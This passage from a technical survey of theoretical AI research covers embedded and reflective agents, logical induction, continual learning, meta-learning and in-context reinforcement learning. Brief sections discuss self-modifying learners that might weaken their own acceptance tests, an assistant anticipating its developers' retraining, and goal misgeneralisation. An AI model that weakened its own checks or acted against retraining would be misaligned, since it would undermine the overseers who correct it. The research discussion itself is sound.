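Leike and colleagues stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now followed, but they didn't construct the necessary beliefs about strategies. Wyeth and colleagues construct these beliefs and prove the result. When the construction uses simplicity weights, which a program can only approximate from below, it requires a program that queries the oracle about its own predictions. Wyeth and colleagues also show that the players needn't know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the 2016 paper had claimed. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

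Players who don't know the game can fail even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. She could win them all by always playing heads, and player 2 could win them all by playing the opposite of her pattern. But both have dogmatic priors that favour their current strategies, so neither tries anything else.

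Thompson sampling solves this problem because it keeps exploring. If all the agents use it over the oracle class, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best reply goes to 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents don't know at first that the others exist. The strategies can be limit-computable. However, the agents may do lasting damage while they explore.

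### Putting the agent inside its hypotheses

These agents can model others like themselves, but each still treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what seems the simplest remedy, an agent called joint AIXI that uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its actions and percepts as one sequence.

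This can fail even in an environment where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct rewards goes to zero, whereas AIXI's usual mixture keeps it above a fixed positive number. The proof uses Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's result on repeated bits. As in their work, normalising the mixture fixes the problem when the environment is deterministic.

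An adversary chooses the bad sequence of actions, which is incomputable. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence, so the theorem shows that its predictor can fail but not whether the agent would behave badly. The predictor fails because Joint AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so its own behaviour lies outside the class of hypotheses it uses to predict that behaviour.

Meulemans and colleagues also use one mixture for actions and percepts, but with a class that contains the agent. They call each hypothesis λ a universe. It gives probabilities for the agent's next action as well as for the next percept. If h is the history, the agent's prediction of the percept e after action a is

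ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a),

where

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

The second line is the formal change from AIXI, which updates its weights only on percepts. This agent also updates them on its own actions. To plan, it picks the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions, out of all possible policies. Every action must have positive probability under ρ, or the formula divides by zero.

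If the mixture gives the true universe positive weight, the agent's predictions of the entire future, including its own actions, converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The true universe depends on the agent's prior and planning method, because these determine how it acts. Choosing a class of universes that includes the true one is therefore circular again. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can consistently model agents that use it as their predictor.

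A second version of the agent plans only a few steps (k) ahead and uses predictions of its own behaviour to estimate the value of what comes after. As it learns to predict its own k-step planning, those predictions extend its planning by another k steps, and so on. Under further assumptions, this agent converges to one that plans without limit. The earlier Self-AIXI worked in a similar way, but it used separate mixtures for policies and environments, so it could not treat its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world.

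Ortega and colleagues called it a self-delusion for an agent to treat its own action as evidence. Suppose an email assistant gives weight 0.99 to a universe where it sends a friendly payment reminder with probability 0.001 and would get a reward of 1 for sending it. It gives the other 0.01 to a universe where it always sends a friendly reminder and gets 0. If it updates on percepts alone, it expects a reward of 0.99 from a friendly reminder. If it also updates on having sent the reminder before estimating the reward, the first universe's weight drops to 0.00099/(0.00099 + 0.01), or 9%, so it expects only 0.09. It would then prefer a formal reminder with a reward of 0.4. Sending the formal reminder rules out the second universe, which corrects the mistake after one step, but other cases may have no such correction.

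### Cooperation between similar agents

Updating on one's own action makes more sense if another agent is likely to choose the same way. Meulemans and colleagues use the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a single round played against an exact copy of oneself. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0.

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Causal decision theory counts only the effects an action causes, so an agent that follows it takes the other player's choice as fixed and defects. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory, in which the agent considers what it should expect given that it takes each action. A copy of the agent will make the same choice, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

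The agent needn't be certain that it faces a copy. Suppose it gives this probability q, whichever action it considers, and believes that any other opponent chooses independently. The expected reward for cooperating minus that for defecting is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 1 = 2q − 1,

so it cooperates if q is above 1/2.

Meulemans and colleagues measure such similarity by comparing the weight of a universe with the product of the separate weights of the agent's policy and its environment. Suppose two companies' assistants negotiate a contract, and each is either tough or conciliatory. If both run on the same model, an assistant might give weight 0.45 to each of the two cases where they are alike and 0.05 to each of the two where they differ. Its total prediction loss is then at most 1.15 bits if they are alike and 4.32 bits if they differ. For an assistant that treats the two policies as independent,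 the bound is 2 bits in either case, so assuming similarity can speed up learning or slow it. On average over the assistant's own prior, the joint mixture never predicts worse than the independent one.

They also prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. Intuitively, a program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones. However, the theorem guarantees only that this information is greater than zero, which may be far too little to raise q above 1/2.

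In repeated games, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, where each policy is nearly the best reply given the agent's own beliefs, including those about similarity. Under additional conditions, they approach an embedded equilibrium, which accounts for the true similarities. Neither result implies that agents will cooperate in general. For example, an agent whose prior treats its policy and environment as independent behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent and defects against its twin.

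Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, and partly because current AI models predict text from the preceding text without distinguishing evidence from interventions. The second reason makes the theory relevant to existing systems, but neither reason shows that the agent should treat its choice as evidence when the similarity exists only in its prior.

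### Difficulties that remain

The convergence results that rely on reflective oracles require all the agents to share the same one, but many reflective oracles exist. For example, if two drivers must pick the same side of the road, "both left" and "both right" are both equilibria. A shared oracle can settle which one the drivers expect, but drivers with different oracles might expect different equilibria and crash. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of one culture or parts of a single mind.

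The theories also barely address physical threats to the agent. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game who knows that nothing in the game can alter the player. Meulemans and colleagues' agent predicts its own actions, but its full planner still chooses among policies as if it would control every future action. An assistant whose developers will retrain it next month doesn't have that control. The version of the agent that relies on its self-predictions could in principle anticipate the retraining, if the universes it considers include ones where the retraining happens.

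Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe, so anything that can happen to other bits can happen to the agent. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

An agent inside the world has to compute its decisions with part of the world's resources. Reflective versions of AIXI can be limit-computable, which makes them easier to approximate than the original, but the approximation may take arbitrarily long. Wyeth and Hutter add that it is unclear how a model with unlimited computing power should treat an agent that improves its own program.

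## What changes when the agent has limited memory and computing time?

AIXItl, Hutter's limited version of AIXI, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps to choose each action. These programs are candidate agents, whereas AIXI's programs are candidate environments. Each candidate agent proposes an action and estimates the reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

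A useless program could be selected by giving an enormous estimate of its reward. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if a formal proof of limited length shows that its estimates never exceed its true expected reward under AIXI's universal prior. To find these proofs, AIXItl generates every string up to the length limit and checks which are valid proofs. By the optimality theorem, no admissible program ever gives a higher estimate than the one AIXItl acts on.

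Each action takes computing time of order t × 2^l. For l = 100, 2^l is about 10^30, although 100 bits is only about 12 characters of text. If each program gets one second, a single action takes one computer about three trillion times the age of the universe. The additional search for proofs takes far longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Hutter expects a direct implementation to work in toy environments at best.

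AIXItl would still have problems on unlimited hardware. A program that handles mail very well but can't prove anything about its future reward has to estimate that reward as zero, so AIXItl ignores it. AIXItl can also switch programs at every step, and the new program may have to continue a plan it didn't start, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game. The programs still estimate expected reward under a universal prior, so a dogmatic prior is as harmful as before.

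AIXI needs little data for some tasks that take an enormous amount of computation. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with a public key. The key and the encrypted text together determine the message, so AIXI has almost nothing left to learn. A real computer would still have to find the key's prime factors. An agent with limited time can therefore be uncertain about facts that follow from its data.

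### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow a reasoner to be uncertain about what follows logically from facts it is sure of. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

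"Logical Induction" proposes treating probabilities as prices in a market. On each day n, every sentence φ of some formal language has a price between 0 and 1, and a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, publishes a growing list of theorems. A trader is a program that, in time polynomial in n, produces a rule for day n that maps all the prices so far to the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell.

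A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems published by then. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these labellings, while its possible gains have no limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 40, the trader has risked at most $20. Every share is then worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ is provable. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling.

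Traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could always profit from the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" by buying it at any price below 50 cents and selling it at any other price. If a trader's orders change continuously from buying at low prices to selling at high ones, the trader must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct a computable logical inductor for any computable process that publishes theorems.

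*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition for why the criterion is so powerful. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a polynomial-time program can identify, a trader could exploit it for unlimited profit. For instance, the price of each sentence must converge, because a trader could buy low and sell high forever if it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents. The limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution that gives every theorem probability 1.

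Logical inductors can also assign reasonable prices to statements before proofs or disproofs are found. Suppose a program can quickly generate a sequence of theorems whose proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on to find. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, long before its proof appears. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π better than chance, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

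A logical inductor's prices are computable, so by Putnam's argument the inductor still predicts some computable sequences badly. But the logical induction criterion ensures that no efficient, continuous trader can make unlimited profits from these failures.

The main weakness is that all these results concern the long run. One can change every price on the first million days and still have a logical inductor. There is also no computable bound on how long a price takes to get close to its limit. If there were, a program could wait until each price was within 1/3 of its limit and then sort sentences by whether the price was above 50 cents. This would separate all the provable sentences of arithmetic from all the refutable ones, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They also point out that it doesn't make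 decisions, including decisions about what to think about next.

### When the best agent never stops learning

Limited memory can keep a learner's risk above a fixed level no matter how many examples it sees. Suppose message scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the learner has to find the threshold above which messages are spam. A learner with 10 bits of memory can end up with at most 1,024 different rules, so for some thresholds its risk is at least 1/2,048. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, likewise state that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can fail on a problem that an ordinary computer can learn, even if the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension.

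An agent that can't store a complete answer may do best to keep adjusting its behaviour. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement learning problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. The definition uses a basis, a set of policies such as all those that one neural network can represent with different weights. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after every history, and the agent acts as that policy would. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always behaves like the same member of the basis. The problem is continual if none of the best available agents ever reaches such a point.

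Whether a problem is continual therefore depends on the basis. Suppose the best action is A on odd days and B on even days. If the basis contains only policies that ignore the date, the best agent has to switch between two of them forever, so the problem is continual. Adding a policy that uses the date makes the problem no longer continual, because the best agent can settle on that policy. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence, and prove that any agent can be described as searching through infinitely many bases that don't contain it. But the example also shows that their definition counts an agent as learning even when it only alternates on a schedule it knew from the start.

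Developers usually train an agent, fix its policy and then deploy it. *Position* (2026) uses Abel and colleagues' definition to argue that deployed agents should continue to learn. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, go further and reject four foundations of reinforcement learning: the MDP, the search for an optimal policy, expected total reward as the measure of success, and test problems divided into episodes. They argue that these foundations support each other. For example, a researcher who wants an optimal policy needs an environment in which one exists and can be learned, and MDPs with resets provide that.

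In place of the MDP they use an arbitrary environment that may depend on the whole history, much as in Leike's formulation. The agent's behaviour replaces the optimal policy as the thing to evaluate, and there is no separate test phase. Their new measure of success compares the agent with modified versions of itself. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as "always use policy π instead". The agent's regret for not making this change is

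(1/T) Σ [Gₜ(φ) − Gₜ],

where the sum runs over the first T steps. Gₜ is the expected discounted reward over the next H steps if the agent continues as usual from its actual history at step t, and Gₜ(φ) is the same quantity if it applies the deviation from then on. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if this regret goes to zero for all of them in every environment.

This measure falls between standard regret and policy regret. The assistant that is always curt, and whose client replies in kind, has zero standard regret. With H = 10 and no discounting, being polite would get roughly ten more pleasant replies in each comparison, so the new measure detects the mistake. But it misses a permanent mistake, such as pressing the wrong button in the two-button problem, because only the first comparison shows a loss. That loss is at most about H, so the average loss goes to zero as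 T grows.

Bowling and Elelimy chose this measure because they want to know how well an agent adapts to the situations it actually meets. They admit that it can't rank agents, because two agents may meet different situations, and that researchers may still need expected reward for benchmarks. The measure is a reasonable test of adaptation, but an agent can do well on it even after its own earlier actions have put it in a bad situation. Bowling and Elelimy leave the design of suitable test environments to future work.

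An agent with limited memory can reduce its history to one of a finite number of agent states. Unlike the states of an MDP, these don't have to contain everything relevant about the past. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou have studied regret bounds in terms of such a compact agent state. An agent with 100 states and two actions has 2^100 deterministic policies, however complicated the environment is. The exponential-weights bound depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is only about 69.

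Getting feedback on all those policies is difficult. Bowling and Elelimy suggest that the agent act partly at random and reweight its results to estimate what another policy would have earned. The estimate is correct on average, but an agent that chooses between two actions at random follows any particular policy for 20 steps only about once in a million attempts. This is the same problem as the 20-choice lock, so a compact state doesn't by itself make long-term consequences easy to learn.

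### Learning as time saved

For some tasks, an agent can check any proposed solution, for example by running tests on a program or a proof checker on a proof. Given enough time, it can solve such a task without learning anything, by trying every possible solution. Achille and Soatto (2025) argue in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that learning helps here by shortening the search rather than by lowering the error rate.

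They start from a method due to Levin and Solomonoff that runs all programs side by side and checks their outputs. Shorter programs get more computing time, and a program of length l gets a share of about 2^(−l). If the best specialised solver A has length ℓ(A) and needs time T_A, the universal method needs at most

2^ℓ(A) × T_A.

This is the same kind of exponential factor that makes AIXItl useless. Solomonoff suggested that experience can shorten the description of a good solver, because the solver can reuse parts of earlier solutions. If it takes 100 bits to describe from scratch but only 20 bits given past solutions, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about a million.

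Achille and Soatto define speed-up as the factor by which training data reduce the time to find a solution. Their theorem states that the largest possible speed-up satisfies

log(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where h is the solution, including the steps that lead to it, and D is the training data. I(h : D) is the algorithmic mutual information, which is roughly the number of bits that D saves in describing h. In the lock example, records that reveal 15 of the 20 choices contain 15 bits of information about the solution, so they can make the search about 33,000 times faster. Records of unrelated locks don't help at all.

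Achille and Soatto extend the theory from ordinary programs to language models that reason step by step. If a model produces a particular successful chain of n steps with probability p, repeated sampling takes about n/p steps to find it. Training that raises p from 2^(−50) to 2^(−10) therefore makes the search 2^40 times faster.

A second theorem limits the logarithm of the speed-up to K(q), the length of the shortest program for the process q that generates the data and the tasks. If that program is 30 bits long, a solver can search through all programs of that length without any data, so data can speed it up by at most a factor of about a billion. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when the source is complex, which they contrast with the usual preference for simplicity. The two ideas are compatible, because a solver may still be faster with a simple source than with a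 complex one where data save much more time.

To predict how the speed-up grows with data, they assume a version of Hilberg's law, under which the information shared by two texts of n tokens each grows as n^β, for some β between 0 and 1. (A token is a word or part of a word.) For a solution of L tokens and n tokens of training data, they obtain

log(speed-up) = L^β − βL/n^(1−β).

With β = 0.5 and L = 10,000, this gives 95 after a million tokens and 99.5 after a hundred million, and it can never exceed 100. Extra data then helps little, except on tasks with longer solutions.

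Hilberg's law is a conjecture about human-written text. Achille and Soatto support it by noting that real models keep improving as a power law, which could not continue forever if the source had bounded complexity. But a source with very large, finite complexity would produce the same curves over the range measured so far. The information I(h : D) is also incomputable, and the theorem concerns the best possible solver, so it gives an upper bound on performance and doesn't predict what a particular network will achieve.

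The assumption that solutions can be checked is the most restrictive. An email assistant can quickly test a spreadsheet formula a million times, but it can't send a client a million replies to see which one works. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that most real problems also require learning what counts as a good solution, but they don't cover that case. For problems with checkable solutions, they recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation, because a system with enough computing power can get high scores by brute force.

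### Agents that modify themselves

An agent could also save time or improve its results by rewriting its own learning program. Wang and colleagues study when such changes preserve the guarantees of i.i.d. classification. Their learner may replace its hypothesis class whenever it can prove that the change increases its utility, measured on finite data.

In their example, a classifier on the numbers from −1 to 1 labels each input by the sign of a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree never makes the best fit to the training data worse, so a learner rewarded for a close fit may keep raising the degree. With 100 different training inputs, a polynomial of degree 99 can match any labels, so the learner can no longer infer anything about new inputs from a perfect fit.

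Wang and colleagues prove that the learner keeps its PAC guarantee if and only if the union of all the classes it could reach has finite VC dimension. The proof applies the standard theorem to that union. Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately isn't enough. A class with a single rule has VC dimension 0, but a learner that can move among infinitely many such classes may be able to reach a rule for every possible labelling of its data.

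They propose accepting a change only if it passes two tests. The new class must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. The error on a separate validation set of n examples must also fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured error and true risk for any rule in the family. Each of the two measured errors can be off by up to ε, so the true risk falls by at least τ. If the learner starts with a risk of 0.3, the best rule in the family has a risk of 0.1, and τ is 0.02, the learner can make at most ten changes.

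The second test can be very strict. Ignoring constants, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where δ is the allowed chance of a misleading validation set. With K = 100, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 validation examples, a change must reduce the error by more than 0.2. With a million examples, a reduction of a little over 0.02 is enough. The agent must also be unable to weaken the tests. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or applying similar tests to any change in them, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

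Without the PAC guarantee, a learner that penalises higher degrees can still approach the best polynomial classifier of any degree, but the number of examples it needs depends on which polynomial that is. Wang and colleagues' theorem also assumes i.i.d. data, but an agent that rewrites itself during deployment usually affects the data it uses to judge its next change. They suggest bounding the reachable classes might still help in that setting, but proving it would require different tools.

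## Do systems trained on many tasks learn to do induction themselves?

Meta-learning trains a program on many tasks and rewards it for learning each new one quickly, so developers don't have to design a learning method by hand. Suppose a developer trains an email assistant on complete records from thousands of offices. The messages within one office depend on each other, and the office changes over time. But if the offices are independent draws from one distribution, each complete record is an i.i.d. example, and the guarantees for i.i.d. data cover the assistant's average performance on new offices from that distribution.

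### Why log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

Let w(ν) be the probability of drawing task ν, and ν(x) the probability that this task produces the sequence x. The network sees only sequences and not which task each came from, so its training data follow the mixture ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x). If the network gives x the probability ρ(x), its expected log loss is

Σ ξ(x) log(1/ρ(x)) = Σ ξ(x) log(1/ξ(x)) + Σ ξ(x) log(ξ(x)/ρ(x)).

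The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is the relative entropy, which is never negative and is zero only if ρ = ξ. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore makes the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture whose prior is the frequencies of the training tasks. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews this argument and the experiments that test it.

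For example, suppose that customers answer each message with probability 0.9 in half of the offices and 0.1 in the other half. With no data from a new office, the best network predicts an answer with probability 0.5. After one answer, the posterior probability that the office is of the first kind is 0.9, so the network's prediction rises to 0.82. After a second answer, the prediction rises to 0.89. The network's weights stay fixed, and its predictions change only because the record it receives as input grows. Researchers call this in-context learning.

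### Tasks outside the training distribution

A network that has learned this mixture perfectly can still do badly in a third kind of office. If customers there answer half the time, its prediction is usually close to 0.9 or 0.1, depending on whether answers or silences have been more common so far. It loses about 1.74 bits per message in the long run, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that always says 0.5. More data from that office won't help, because the mixture gives no weight to the right hypothesis.

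Training determines even less about the network's predictions on records that never occur in it, such as records longer than any training example. Those predictions don't affect the training loss, so the argument above allows them to be anything. Training on more kinds of office helps with those kinds, but by the No Free Lunch argument for series of problems, it doesn't show what the next kind will be like.

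Real networks also only approximate the mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyzes how much this matters. Suppose the network's expected loss on a whole sequence is η bits above the minimum. Averaged over tasks, weighted by how often they occur in training, the total squared error of its predictions exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, or 0.007 for η = 0.01. But for a single task with weight w, the excess can be of order η/w. If η = 0.01 and w is one in a million, the exact mixture's total error is at most about 14, while the network's can be in the thousands.

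The proof shows how a network could have such a failure with little effect on its average loss. Suppose a task always produces the same sequence of bits, and that sequence begins with a string that starts only one in a million training sequences. If the network guesses the next 10,000 bits after that string, its average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits because the string is so rare, but all 10,000 predictions are useless in that task.

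Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models with excellent average scores do badly in rare situations. They prove that such failures are compatible with low loss, but not that trained networks have them. They drafted the proofs with AI tools and then checked them. Their theorem also supports adding important rare tasks to the training data as a remedy. If a family of such tasks makes up 1% of the training sequences and the network still comes within 0.01 bits of the minimum loss, its average error on that family is at most about 9 higher than that of the ideal predictor for the family.

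### Networks trained on random programs

If the tasks are random programs, the mixture can approach the universal prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with programs in a simple language of seven instructions. Since a random program may run forever, they stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. Most random programs produce nothing of interest, so the team sampled from a distribution that favoured the better ones, which raised the yield by a factor of 137. They proved that this preserves universality in the limit, as long as the distribution is computable, gives every finite program a positive probability and gives each infinite program probability zero.

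They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. They first checked the method on a problem where the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, because its exact Bayesian solution is known. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits, the largest Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) matched the exact solution. So did the largest LSTM, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did better, although the exact method works at any length. Both types had learned the same solution, so the difference must come from their architectures.

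Genewein and colleagues review an earlier experiment that gives similar evidence, using coins whose bias changed at unknown times. Over 256 flips, the trained networks' total loss was within about 0.01 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) of the exact Bayesian method's. Networks trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, and so did the exact method designed for the first pattern.

The exact solution for the outputs of random programs can't be computed, so the networks were compared with an upper bound calculated from the lengths of the programs. All the networks did better than this bound, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call it loose. They also tested whether the training carried over to 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and found only a small gain in accuracy for the Transformers. They say they can't guarantee that the networks are universal in the way Solomonoff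 induction is.

They also note that random programs don't necessarily give high probability to the tasks people care about. If those tasks follow the universal prior of a different machine, the bound in Li and Teng's theorem multiplies η by up to 4^c, where c is the largest difference between the two machines' program lengths. With c = 10, that factor is about a million. One response is to improve the programs during training. In 2026, Aditya Cowsik and colleagues had the program generator evolve together with the network.

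### Evidence from larger models

Nobody can compute the exact mixture for a language model's training data, so researchers test these models indirectly. One test is compression, since a predictor with a log loss of L bits can compress the data to about L bits. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained only on text, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size and speech to 21.0%. The specialised formats reached 61.7% for images (PNG) and 30.3% for speech (FLAC). The model could therefore find patterns in kinds of data it wasn't trained on. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than the gigabyte of data it compressed.

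Small models don't seem to have this ability. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues trained small Transformers on text, images and audio (*Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, 2025). The networks compressed new data well if it was of a kind they had been trained on, but transfer to other kinds was generally weak. The largest network had about 20 million parameters, and Genewein and colleagues infer that transfer appears somewhere between that size and a billion. But the two experiments used different training data, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

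A second test checks whether a model's current prediction equals the average of its possible predictions after the next observation, weighted by the probability it assigns to each outcome. Any Bayesian predictor must have this property when the order of the data doesn't matter. In the office example, the network starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.82 after an answer or 0.18 after a silence, which average to 0.5. Fabian Falck and colleagues tested leading language models of the time and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a network that has reached the minimum loss. This is correct, but it means the theory alone doesn't determine how any particular model will behave.

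Ebtekar and colleagues add that training data can't fully explain good performance on unfamiliar inputs, even if the data are perfect samples from the universal prior. By the No Free Lunch argument, the network or its training method must favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. Histograms can approximate any function, just as neural networks can, so that ability alone doesn't explain the performance.

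Ebtekar and colleagues collect evidence, which they call preliminary, that suggests networks are biased towards simple functions before training. In a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A randomly chosen setting that fits the data is therefore likely to behave like a narrow network, and experiments have found that such settings generalise well. Small networks can represent small logic circuits, which are related to short programs but aren't the same thing. Another result links a measure of the weights in one common architecture to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function, but nobody has shown that ordinary training keeps this measure low. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend studying the biases that networks have before training.

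### Learning to act from a record

Meta-learning can also produce a network that chooses actions. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained one with ordinary supervised learning in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Each training example came from a randomly drawn task and contained a record of earlier interactions, a current state, and the best action in that state as the label. In a new task, the network samples an action from its prediction, adds the result to the record, and repeats the process without changing its weights.

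If the network predicts the labels perfectly, the probability it gives to action a after the record D is

P(a | D) = Σ P(τ | D) P(a | τ),

where the sum runs over tasks τ, and P(a | τ) is the probability that the best policy for τ takes action a. Sampling from this distribution is the same as drawing a task from the posterior and acting optimally for it, which is Thompson sampling. The network therefore explores, although no training example rewards exploration. Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for whole episodes, using a slightly modified version of their method.

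The proof assumes that the actions in the training records depended only on what had already been observed. Records of an expert who knows more about the task break this assumption and can lead to the self-delusion described earlier. If no task is more than C times as common in testing as in training, the regret bound for MDPs grows in proportion to C. The bound is infinite if a test task never occurs in training.

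In bandits with five arms, the network did about as well over 500 rounds as Thompson sampling and the standard optimistic algorithm. It could also improve on its training data. When the rewards were linear in some features of the arms, it explored almost as efficiently as an algorithm that was given the features, although its training records came from a Thompson sampler that ignored them. In another test, an agent had to find an invisible goal in a grid of 100 squares. After training on 80 goals, the network was tested on the other 20, given only a record of random movements. It earned an average reward of 61.5, compared with 1.1 for the random movements.

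These problems were small. The method also needs the best action as a label, though labels from an agent trained by reinforcement learning worked nearly as well. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats the method as one case of a general framework for training networks on environments drawn from a prior.

### Training on finitely many environments

A network may also memorise its training environments. Dibya Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2021 that this causes a problem in reinforcement learning even when the agent sees the full state of every environment. In their example, an agent guesses what an image shows and can keep guessing until it is right.

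An assistant that files invoices could have the same problem. Suppose the accounting system rejects an invoice until it has the right code, and the screen looks the same after every rejection. The assistant memorised the codes of 200 suppliers in training, so the best policy during training was to enter the right code at once. Then a new supplier appears, whose code is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The trained policy enters A, and if that is wrong, it keeps entering A forever. A policy that remembers its last attempt needs 1.4 attempts on average. Even a policy without memory needs only about 2 if it picks at random each time, entering A with probability 0.55 and B otherwise.

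An agent that is uncertain which environment it is in faces a problem with a hidden state, which Ghosh and colleagues call an epistemic POMDP. The best policy for this problem may need memory or randomness, although the best policy for the training environments needs neither. A policy that is optimal in training can therefore be arbitrarily bad in new environments. They proposed training several policies on different samples of the environments and penalising them for disagreeing, which improved results on several video games.

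More training on the same 200 suppliers won't teach the assistant to try a second code, because its first attempt always works. A network can overfit to tasks just as a classifier can overfit to messages, and the remedies are similar. The developer can add suppliers or prevent the network from memorising them.

Language models have had trouble acting on what they know. The LMAct benchmark gave models up to a million tokens of expert demonstrations for six interactive tasks, including chess and tic-tac-toe. Genewein and colleagues report that the leading models of the time could explain how to play tic-tac-toe optimally but consistently failed to play that way, and that further demonstrations often didn't help. They judged that performance on interactive tasks was still brittle in early 2026. These results are evidence that a model can predict well and still act poorly, but developers have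 since replaced the models tested, so the results are a poor guide to what the newest systems can do.

### What a competent agent must encode

Jonathan Richens and colleagues asked in 2025 what must be true of an agent that already does well at many goals. They assume an environment with finitely many visible states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The goals combine up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

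Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 when n = 101 and 0.022 when n = 1,001. In this sense, an agent that is competent at enough long goals must encode a predictive model of its environment.

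The proof in effect has the agent bet on whether s′ will follow at most k times, or more than k times, in n − 1 tries of action a in state s. The agent's first action shows which bet it has taken. A competent agent takes the bet that is more likely to succeed, so the value of k at which it switches reveals roughly how often s′ follows. Such an estimate cannot be guaranteed for an agent that is competent only at one-step goals.

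The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores this model in a recognisable form or plans with it. It also assumes that the environment has no traps and that the agent is good at a set of goals that includes the unusual bets used in the proof. An assistant that is good only at ordinary office work doesn't meet the second condition. Studies of trained networks give more direct evidence. Genewein and colleagues cite work on the chess program Leela Chess Zero, whose intermediate layers represent future board positions.

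### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can have an accurate model of its environment and use it for the wrong purpose. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. For example, the CoinRun agent ran to the right instead of toward the coin.

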